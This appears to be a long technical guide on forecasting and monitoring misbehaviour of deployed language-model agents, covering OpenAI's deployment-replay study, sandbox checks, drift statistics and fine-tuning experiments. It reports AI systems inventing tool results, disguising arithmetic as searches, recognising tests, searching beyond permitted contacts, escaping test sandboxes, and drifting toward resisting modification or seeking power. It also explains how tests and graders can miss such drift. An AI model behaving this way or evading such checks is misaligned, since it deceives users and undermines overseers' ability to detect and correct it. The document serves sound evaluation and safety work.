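The procedure, called Deployment Simulation, begins with a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model, Y. The researchers keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest. The new model, X, writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and a language model with fixed instructions then grades every response for each known kind. Write r(X→Y) for the share of responses that show a given misbehaviour when X answers messages from Y's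 traffic, and r(X) for the share when X is in live use. The forecast is simply

r(X) ≈ r(X→Y)

After release, the researchers apply the same graders to live traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and all API traffic, so it provides little direct evidence of how a shop would use these models.

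The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to work in the background. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, calls the forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

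### How good the forecasts were

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, this means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. This figure combines the GPT-5.4 forecasts with retrospective ones for earlier models. According to OpenAI, the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied in quality, as these examples from the study show. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

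| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was most accurate for false claims about tools, in the first row. Their rate more than tripled between the two models, and replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in the last row, where the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21.

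Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing set of "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases across three model changes, the live rate of one of these behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

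The other method was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay had the smaller error for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the study's first registered hypothesis failed. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably regard the large changes as the most important, but an operator cannot know beforehand which behaviours will change that much, so it cannot trust replay only for those.

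Replay also estimated rates better than the Challenging Prompts did for six of the nine behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation.

The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before it first appeared in live use, with GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. But they ran this check after the behaviour had appeared, and finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the audit would find others.

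### Two sources of error

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could replay it on its own traffic as well as on GPT-5.2's. This let them separate two sources of error. Written as ratios:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. In the first bracket, the model and the sandbox are the same and only the conversations differ, so it measures the effect of using old traffic. The second bracket compares GPT-5.4 in the sandbox with GPT-5.4 in live use on the same kind of traffic. It measures *fidelity*, or how closely the sandbox reproduces live conditions. The two errors can cancel. If the old traffic doubles the rate and the sandbox halves it, the forecast will match the real rate.

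The sandbox caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect sandbox, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the model's responses with different software from the live product's. They say they have since fixed this.

The age of the traffic also mattered, though less. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also updating its system prompts during this period, so changes in customers' requests may explain only part of the variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods, and they now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

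### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is harder for an agent that edits files and calls outside services, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. An untested model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4.

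The simulating model could consult the original session and repeat the recorded reply whenever the agent made the same call. It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where it could run commands that didn't need network access. It could also search a database of past calls and replies for examples, and it had read-only access to some network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated replies, so a different judge might have detected flaws that it missed. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic, a check that is more useful to an operator, and the rates of misbehaviour roughly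 matched the real ones.

The original session is also less helpful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, so the simulation may be least reliable for the updates that change behaviour most.

### Recognising a test

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Replay should reduce this problem because its inputs are real conversations. Williams and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model read finished transcripts and classify each one as a test or a real conversation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every conventional test set.

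The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 26.8% in a group of tests for scheming. Broader reasoning about who might be checking the answer, which they call metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones. In the conventional tests, it ranged from 0.84% to 76%.

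The contrast is large partly because the conventional tests included mathematics competition questions and standard coding exercises, which are easy to recognise as tests. Tests that the shop adapts from real customer messages should be harder to spot. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own evaluations, many of which come from production traffic.

### What outsiders can do without private data

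Researchers outside a company have no access to its conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Their estimates differed from live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. From the WildChat results, they also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

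Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate, which is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones but not to detect a doubling. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to tool use and longer tasks than for the rest, which is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's reasoning, but withholding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment behaviours only from 3.6 to 4.0.

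WildChat would be a poor substitute for the shop's own records, because it contains few conversations like those of the shop's customers. It is more useful to a researcher who wants to give several companies' models the same large set of ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, but they point out that the grader was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's own models. Outsiders also cannot check the accuracy of such forecasts for another company, because that requires the company's private data.

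### Using replay after release

An operator can use the same procedure on a system that is already live. The first step is the fidelity check, in which the shop runs the current agent on last week's conversations in the sandbox and compares its failure rate with the live agent's rate in those conversations. The agent and inputs are the same, so a difference too large for chance suggests a problem with the sandbox. Suppose the live agent wrongly approved 1.7% of requests and the sandboxed one only 0.6%. The cause may be that the copied database contains today's order records, which already show last week's refunds, so the agent declines to pay them again. The shop would then have to restore each record to its state at the time of the conversation, as OpenAI did with its code.

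The shop should make this comparison separately for routine and disputed requests, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. It should also check fidelity on conversations it did not use to build the sandbox. Nubank, for example, used half of a set of 8,000 real conversations to configure its simulators and the other half to check them. Even then, a good result applies only to the current agent, because an update that uses the tools differently may depend on parts of the sandbox that nobody has checked.

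Once the sandbox is good enough, replay can separate behavioural drift from input shift. In the earlier example, disputes grew from 10% to 30% of requests while failures on disputes rose from 8% to 22%. If the first figures belong to January and the second to June, replaying both versions of the agent on both months' conversations would give these failure rates:

| | January's conversations | June's conversations |
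|---|---|---|
| January's agent | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| June's agent | 3.1% | 7.3% |

Differences between the rows come from the agent and those between the columns from the customers. If the shop has changed its refund rules, it can score the saved responses again under the new rules to see the effect of that change alone. The shop can get the top right figure only if January's agent is still available, which it may not be if the provider has retired the model.

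In long conversations, replay can understate how much the two agents differ, because June's agent has to continue from what January's agent said. If January's agent has already promised a refund, for example, June's agent may simply honour the promise. The shop could replay only the agent's first response in some conversations, or use a simulated customer to continue them. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but those forecasts concerned ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

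### Why run both

Replay will usually miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Smaller operators can also miss more common failures. If the shop replays 3,000 conversations a month and its agent reveals another customer's address once in 10,000, the month's replay has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. A fixed battery can put the agent in that situation fifty times in one night.

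Sampling can help a little. The shop might take half its replayed conversations from disputes, which make up only 10% of traffic, then weight the results for disputes and other conversations by their true shares of traffic to estimate the overall failure rate. OpenAI's more elaborate tool, LASER, combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick the conversations most worth evaluating. Neither approach can find failures in situations that no customer has yet created.

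A fixed battery, by contrast, contains only the cases its writers thought of. The shop therefore has good reason to run both, using the battery to track known risks over time and replay to see how the agent handles current requests. When replay turns up a new kind of failure, the shop can remove the customer's details and add the case to the battery. An operator with no right to reuse its conversations has to rely on the battery and should revise it more often.

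### Fixing the scoring

The operator should decide how to score responses before seeing any. If the grader is a language model, its version and instructions need to stay fixed, because a stricter grader makes an unchanged agent look worse. Alcobaça and colleagues apply the same graders to the old and new versions, and require any new grader to score the saved baseline conversations too. They also decide in advance what standard a new version must meet. Even an unchanged grader makes mistakes, so the operator should save complete transcripts that someone can check or rescore.

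Testers should score attempts separately from completed actions. In one of Voroshilov's experiments, a simulated manager complained three times that the agent had emailed too few people. The agent responded by searching for contacts outside the permitted group in all fifteen runs, but it emailed such people in only two. A grader that checked only sent messages would have reported a 13% failure rate and missed the searches in the other thirteen runs. The shop could likewise record every time the agent opens an unrelated customer's order, even if the agent reveals nothing from it.

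Voroshilov also sorted failures by cause. Some came from contradictory records, and others from carelessness in a permitted task, as when the agent revealed up to fifty clients' addresses to one another. He counted only the rest as the agent going beyond its instructions. He limited each run to 120 steps and marked runs that reached the limit as unfinished. Otherwise, an agent that ran out of steps before doing any harm would look safe.

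### Resetting between runs

Every probe should start from the same saved state. Suppose the first probe leads the agent to refund an order and the second asks for a refund on that order under a false pretext. If the database still contains the first refund, the agent will refuse the second because the customer already has the money. The grader will record a pass, although the agent never had to recognise the false pretext.

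The reset has to cover the order database, the payment ledger, any files the agent has written and its memory. If a probe starts with a customer's saved memory, the shop discards whatever the agent adds to it. Probes that run at the same time need separate copies of the database. To check that the reset is complete, the shop can run the battery in a different order. If a probe's failure rate depends on which probes ran before it, the reset missed something.

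If a customer bought a coat 12 days before the first test, the purchase will be 42 days old by the next month's run, and the right answer will have changed. Voroshilov told his agent in its prompt that the date was 11 August 2026. The shop would also need to give its tools the same fixed date, or the agent would see conflicting information.

### Testing the sandbox itself

Voroshilov found four faults in his sandbox, none of which produced an error message. Each looked like something the agent had done.

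- When the agent wrote a search in a form that the tool did not recognise, the tool returned an empty list. The agent concluded that nobody matched and stopped, which looked like caution or laziness.
- The tool ignored misspelt field names. An agent that tried to filter the contacts received all 415 of them and believed it had filtered them, which looked like disregard for the rules.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures. The agent had no way to notice that it had looked up the wrong client, so it seemed careless.
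- The database listed the most compliant contacts first, and a search returned only the first fifty. An agent that searched too widely still received permissible names, so it appeared to obey the rules whatever it tried.

The last fault was the most serious because it hid the behaviour the study was meant to measure. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. He had already invalidated six pilot runs because of the first three faults, and he now discarded another 45.

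His analysis contained two more errors. A summary table left out one of the scored rules, so a violation in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zero. He also initially counted emails blocked by a safeguard as sent, which reversed the result of his comparison between safeguards. He now runs a script of fifteen checks before each experiment.

When tests are repeated, the sandbox can also break between runs. If an update to the shop's simulated order search makes it return nothing for order numbers in lower case, the agent will decline more refunds. Its rate of wrongful approvals will fall, and the shop may mistake this for an improvement in the agent. A fault present from the first run won't create a false change, but it can hide a real change in the agent's behaviour.

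The shop can turn these lessons into a checklist and run it before every battery:

1. Send each tool a malformed request and a misspelt field name. It should return the same error as the live tool.
2. Look up two different orders and one that doesn't exist. The tool should return two different records and a "not found" message.
3. Search too widely on purpose. The results should include records that the agent has no business seeing.
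4. Look up an order twice, then refund it and look again. The record should change only after the refund.
5. Attempt one permitted refund and one that a filter blocks. The log should show the first as completed and the second as blocked.
6. Run a simple program that approves every refund and another that refuses every one. The first should fail all the fraud probes, and the second should fail all the legitimate claims.
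7. Reset the sandbox and compare it with the saved copy, including memory, files and the date.
8. Count the failures of each kind in a few transcripts by hand. The summary should contain every kind and give the same totals.
9. Compare the recorded configuration with the one actually running.

These checks take little time because most of them don't involve the model. The fidelity check with replayed conversations takes longer, so the shop might repeat it only when the agent, the tools or the sandbox has changed.

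### Keeping the agent inside

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached the systems of real organisations. Both companies were testing hacking ability, and a refund agent could do far less harm. But continual testing takes this risk many more times than a single test before release. If each run had a one in 100,000 chance of affecting something real, running 200 probes every night would have about an even chance of doing so within a year.

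The sandbox should therefore hold no real passwords or payment details, and its network should block all outside connections, whatever the agent tries. The shop should check that the block works before each battery of tests, because network changes made after it built the sandbox can open a path out. It should allow read-only connections, like those that Nubank and OpenAI allow, only as an exception and for a stated reason. These connections stop the agent from altering records, but each query still sends text out of the sandbox, and in a replayed conversation that text may include a customer's details.

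## Telling a real change from noise

Suppose the shop runs the same 600 probes when it releases its agent and again in June. The agent fails 12 probes at release (2.0%) and 21 in June (3.5%). Its response policy may have changed, but the number of failures would also vary between runs of an unchanged agent. Before rolling anything back, the shop needs to know how large a difference chance alone can produce.

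### Testing the system against itself

A *null test* measures the noise directly. The shop runs the same version twice and compares the two runs as if they came from different versions. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference comes from chance or a fault in the testing. A biased grader doesn't spoil the test, because it is equally biased in both runs. Chen and colleagues ran a null test by asking the same version of GPT-3.5 their opinion questions twice.

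Null tests can also expose faults in the set-up. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) examines techniques that make a model cheaper to run. In one, a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them under a rule that provably leaves the probabilities of its output unchanged, apart from rounding. Answers produced this way should score the same as ordinary ones. If they score differently while two ordinary runs agree with each other, the software that produced them is at fault. During development, this check revealed two defects that would otherwise have looked like a loss of quality. The shop can do something similar by running its release version through the set-up it built for the new version.

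### One comparison, worked through

Dozens of null tests would be expensive, but if the probes are independent, a formula predicts how much their results would vary. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n probes, it is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For the shop, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.0196 + 0.0338) / 600], or about 0.94 percentage points. A measured difference falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval for the rise is 1.5 ± 1.85 points, or from −0.35 to +3.35. The interval includes zero, so the rise is not statistically significant.

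The *minimum detectable change* is the smallest true change that the test would detect in 80% of runs at a 5% false-alarm rate. A measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured differences vary around the true change, and 80% of them are no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. The minimum detectable change is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or about 2.6 points for the shop.

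If the agent's failure rate really has risen by 1.5 points, a battery of this size has only about a 36% chance of showing it. To find such a rise in 80% of runs, the shop would need

n = 2.8² × (0.0196 + 0.0338) / 0.015² ≈ 1,860 probes per run.

Halving the minimum detectable change takes about four times as many probes. For serious failures, the shop may want more than an 80% chance of detection. According to Kaplan's study of drift, raising the chance to 90% multiplies the minimum detectable change by 1.16, and raising it to 95% multiplies it by 1.29.

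Small batteries can also overestimate the changes they detect. With 600 probes, a measured rise must be at least 1.85 points to be significant, so if the true rise is 1.5 points, every run that detects it will overestimate it.

### What a "no change" result can hide

A change can be real without being statistically significant, so the shop should report how large a change its result leaves possible. The usual method uses the 90% confidence interval, because it tests each end separately at the 5% level. Here that interval runs from about −0.05 to +3.05 points. The shop can therefore rule out a rise of more than about 3.1 points, but its result is still compatible with a failure rate of 5%, two and a half times the original.

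Showing that nothing has changed can take more probes than finding a change. If the agent still fails 2% of probes and the shop wants an 80% chance of ruling out a shift of more than one point in either direction, it needs about 3,400 probes per run. The shop should set the one-point tolerance before the run, because afterwards it will be tempting to accept whatever bound the results support.

The standard error formula gives zero when there are no failures, so it can't show how much uncertainty remains. The shop can instead calculate which failure rates would make a run with no failures unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. If the agent passes all 600 probes, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that it fails such probes less than about 0.5% of the time. If the agent withholds another customer's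 address in all 50 attempts to obtain it, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 trials with no failures. Even OpenAI's replay of over a million conversations has a lower limit on the rates it can measure.

### Comparing the same probes

The calculation so far treats the two runs as separate samples, although they contain the same 600 probes. A *paired comparison* uses each probe's result in both runs. Probes with the same verdict both times cancel out. If b probes have started to fail and c have stopped failing, the rise is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

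SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose 12 probes failed at release and 21 fail in June. If 11 of the original 12 fail again, along with ten that passed at release, then b = 10 and c = 1, the standard error is 0.55 points, and the rise of 1.5 points is significant. It is also significant under an exact test (p = 0.012), which is safer with so few changed results. If only one of the original 12 fails again, then b = 20 and c = 11, the standard error is 0.93 points, and pairing has barely reduced it.

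Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing helps when the two versions tend to do badly on the same probes. Pairing requires no extra test runs, so the shop should always save results probe by probe. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically cuts the variance of a difference by about half. Most of those pairs were different models tested on public benchmarks. Two versions of one agent may be more alike, in which case pairing would help more.

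### Repeating probes or adding new ones

Wang separates two sources of noise. A model gives different answers to the same question, and a different choice of equally good questions would have given a different score. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces only the first kind of noise, but in most of Wang's comparisons the first kind was larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

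Adding new questions reduces both kinds of noise. In an example from Miller, a test of 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. With one answer to each of 1,980 different questions, it would detect a difference of about 4.2 points. But somebody has to write the new questions and decide what counts as a correct answer, while repeating existing questions takes only computing time.

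The choice also depends on what the shop wants to claim. Repeating the battery is enough to show that the agent has changed on these 600 probes. To claim that the agent handles disputes worse in general, the shop needs enough different disputes to represent the ones it hasn't tested.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, because this changes the system under test and can even increase the noise. For example, an agent might normally approve one borderline claim 55% of the time and another 45% of the time. At temperature zero it might always approve the first and always refuse the second, so the score would depend heavily on which claims the shop included. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions whose difficulty varies evenly, the variance due to the choice of questions triples at temperature zero. The shop would also miss a drift from 55%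 to 95%, since the agent would approve the first claim every time both before and after the change.

### Paraphrases count for less than they seem to

The shop might reach 600 probes by writing 100 situations and having a language model phrase each in six ways. An agent that misjudges a situation will often misjudge all six versions, so these are not 600 independent pieces of evidence. With m paraphrases of each situation, and a correlation ρ between the results for paraphrases of the same situation, the effective number of probes is

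n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.4, the divisor is 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, so the 600 probes give as much information as 200 independent ones. The standard error grows from 0.94 to 1.63 points, and the minimum detectable change from 2.6 to 4.6 points. Detecting the 1.5-point rise would take about 5,600 probes per run instead of 1,860. By the 3/n rule, 600 clean results would then rule out only rates above about 1.5%.

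The divisor of 3 is realistic, since it is the largest Kaplan found in his main comparisons, where each question also had six paraphrases. Miller reports a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correct standard error there was three times the naive one, so the effective sample was about a ninth of its apparent size.

The shop should label each probe with its situation so that a statistical program can group related probes and make the correction. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes these corrected errors and the number of probes needed. Kaplan instead draws whole questions at random with replacement, keeping all the paraphrases of each question, and does this 10,000 times, recalculating the difference each time to see how much it varies.

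He also applies the arithmetic to published work on fine-tuning. Telling a 0.4% rate of misaligned answers from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Betley and colleagues' evaluation, which other studies have reused, has eight questions, and asking each of them hundreds of times still gives only eight independent questions.

### Measuring drift of a known size

Kaplan tested these methods on drift he created himself, so he knew which comparisons should show a change. He used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. He fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The baseline was a copy trained only on correct answers, because even that training had side effects. With reasoning off, it lowered Qwen's refusal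 rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points.

Of the three batteries, one tested whether the model would turn down resources or powers that its task didn't require, and another tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these two had 30 questions in six paraphrases. The third had 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classified the replies.

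Every version answered every probe twice, and comparing the two sets of answers gave 40 null tests per battery. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about two in 40 should show a difference by chance. Two did on the first battery, one on the second and none on the third. In the comparisons with a breakdown of variability, all on the first battery, the tested models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of it and the classifier for 2% to 16%. Asking more questions would therefore have improved precision a lot, and using a better classifier only a little.

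The smallest detectable drift depended on how the model behaved to begin with. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the acceptable answer to about 95% of the first battery's probes, so its results varied little and a drift of about 3 points was detectable. With reasoning off, or with Llama, the smallest detectable drift was between 6.5 and 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. An operator with a battery that size might see no significant change after an update that made its system comply with one more harmful request in ten.

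Kaplan also found that the same unmodified model scored up to about 3 points differently on different rented servers. In one case it scored 2.8 points lower on a later server, a barely significant difference. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when he excluded replies that took no clear position, so the classifier's handling of unclear replies may explain most of it. Either way, it is safest to run the old and new versions on the same server on the same day.

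### Drift that reasoning hid

The most important result came from running the same fine-tuned copies of Qwen with reasoning on and off. The first three rows of the table show the change on the first battery, in percentage points relative to the copy trained on correct advice. The last two rows show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
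|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Acceptable answers, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Acceptable answers, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

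At 75% harmful training data, the test with reasoning on found a drop of 1.2 points and ruled out a drop of more than about 3. By the standards set out above, this is a good "no change" result. However, the bound was valid only for the configuration that Kaplan had tested. With reasoning off, the same weights gave an acceptable answer 30.4 points less often.

A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, the drop at 75% was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points when the model first reasoned for up to 256 tokens, or a few sentences. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, the drop was 15 points, compared with 23 when the model answered directly, although the evidence that the dots helped is weak. Fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an acceptable answer, so the model did not seem to be reasoning its way to a bad answer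 and then concealing it. Reasoning may have hidden the change because the training examples contained none, so training mainly affected how the model answers directly.

Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting. The shop should therefore test its agent both at the setting customers get and with reasoning off. The second test doesn't show how the live agent behaves, but it shows what problems might appear if the setting later changes.

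Retries can also hide drift. When Qwen ran out of tokens before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. This happened at least once on 30% to 40% of the probes for the two fine-tuned copies in his first experiment. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the drop at 75% was 4.4 points and statistically significant. More of the drift may have been in the attempts with the longest reasoning. An operator that silently reruns timeouts could lose the same evidence, so it should count the timeouts.

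The study is a preprint by a single author, and its exact numbers may not carry over to other systems. Both models are small, and Kaplan produced the drift by deliberate fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show that a provider's ordinary update would have the same effect. Most of the training mixtures had only one training run, and he calculated the detectable changes and the bounds after the experiments. The gap between 1.2 and 30.4 points is far too large to be due to chance, but it is unknown how often drift is hidden this way in larger commercial models.

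### Changes that an average hides

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of tests covering seven kinds of behaviour. Training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But that average included a drop of about 18 points in the rate of acceptable answers about resources and powers.

The shop's nine extra failures could have the same explanation. Suppose its 600 probes fall into six groups of 100, with two failures in each group at release. In June, five groups still have two failures, but the group with forged delivery photographs has 11. The overall failure rate has risen by 1.5 points, which is not significant, but the rate in that one group has risen by 9 points.

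Testing six groups separately gives six chances of a false alarm. An exact test on the forged photographs gives p ≈ 0.02, which would be significant if the shop had planned to test only that group. Because the shop looked at all six and picked the worst, it should require a p-value below about 0.05/6, or 0.008. The sensible next step is to write new probes with forged photographs and run them on both versions. Kaplan did this for the two behaviours that had moved most in his broad battery. On new questions, the 18-point fall shrank to 12 points, as typically happens when researchers pick out a result because it was large.

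Changes can also cancel out within a group, if the agent starts approving some false claims and stops approving others. *RADE*, a proposal by Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) for evaluating deployed language models, includes a measure that would show this. It is the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

gₜ(x) is the outcome version t produces for request x, such as answering, declining, escalating or authorising an action. If the agent now refunds 30 claims it used to decline, and declines 30 it used to refund, the refund rate is unchanged, but D is 10% on a battery of 600 requests. The shop can then read those 60 cases and decide whether the new outcomes are better.

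Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that D misses a change in what an answer says when the type of outcome stays the same. They propose the measure without testing it, and they assume in their formula that each version always chooses the same outcome for a given request, which real agents don't do. If an unchanged agent approves a borderline claim 90% of the time, two runs will disagree on it 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In Kaplan's study of cheaper inference, two runs of the same model on a hard mathematics or programming problem both succeeded or both failed in only 31 of 40 cases. The shop therefore has to compare D with the disagreement rate in a null test.

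Comparing the wording of responses would make it harder to tell a real change from noise, because a model can reword a refusal and still be refusing. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) found several different wordings among repeated answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. The study measures only word overlap and describes one of its models inconsistently, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

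### When the grader changes

A short formula shows how far a change of grader can distort a comparison. Let f be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and a the share of good responses that it wrongly fails. The measured failure rate is then

s × f + a × (1 − f)

Suppose the grader was perfect at release and the agent fails 2.0% of probes. If the company that makes the grading model then updates it, and the new version wrongly fails 1.5% of good responses, the measured failure rate becomes 0.020 + 0.015 × 0.98, or about 3.5%. This would account for the shop's whole rise, although the agent hasn't changed.

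Such differences between graders are common. In Kaplan's study of cheaper inference, a second language model regraded some of the answers on the same seven-point scale. The two graders largely agreed on which answers were better, but the second scored them 0.36 points lower on average. Kaplan had chosen 0.3 points as the smallest difference of practical interest. An operator that switched from the first grader to the second between runs would have seen a larger drop than that even if the model had not changed.

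If the grader stays the same, subtracting the first run's measured failure rate from the second's gives (s − a) × (f₂ − f₁), where s is the share of failures the grader flags, a is the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags, and f₁ and f₂ are the true failure rates. The subtraction cancels the constant part of the grader's error, which is why Kaplan argues that a grader need not be more capable than the model it grades. But a mediocre grader still understates the change. Kaplan's classifier recognised only 77% of known harmful medical answers, so, ignoring false alarms, it would have measured a true rise of 10 points as about 7.7. A grader also cannot detect a change made up entirely of failures it doesn't recognise.

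The argument also assumes that s and a are the same for both versions' responses. An update that makes the agent more polite might lead an unchanged grader to overlook more of its mistakes. The shop should therefore have a person check a sample of responses from each version without knowing which version wrote them. If the grader itself has to change, following Nubank's rule of rescoring the saved baseline ensures that the same grader scores both runs.

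### Choosing the baseline

The shop could compare each run with the previous one or with the run at release. Suppose the agent's failure rate rises by 0.4 percentage points a month from 2.0% at release, and the shop runs 600 independent probes every month. Each comparison with the previous month has at most about a 7% chance of showing a significant rise. After eight months, the agent fails 5.2% of probes. The comparison with release then has about an 85% chance of detecting the rise, while the comparison with the previous month would still probably miss the latest increase.

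Comparing each run with the previous one is still useful for dating a sudden change. If failures jump between May and June, the shop knows which month's updates to examine, whereas a comparison with the release baseline shows only that something has changed since January. The shop should make both comparisons every time.

Intended changes complicate this because they leave a permanent difference from the release version. The shop can add a baseline for the updated agent, but it should keep the original. If it resets the baseline after every update whose effect looks small, a series of small declines can again add up unnoticed.

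A baseline also needs more than one run. If the release version failed 12 probes by chance when its average is 16, every later version will look worse than it is. Kaplan noticed this in a pilot for his study of inference. With one baseline answer per prompt, about half the variance in each version's score was shared with the other versions, because all of them were compared with the same answer and so shared its random variation. Averaging two baseline answers reduced the shared part to 12%.

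Saved results come from an earlier day and perhaps a different server, so while the release version is still available, the shop can run it again alongside the current agent. If both now fail more probes than the release version did in January, the cause is more likely to be the sandbox, the grader or the provider's servers than the agent's own updates.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

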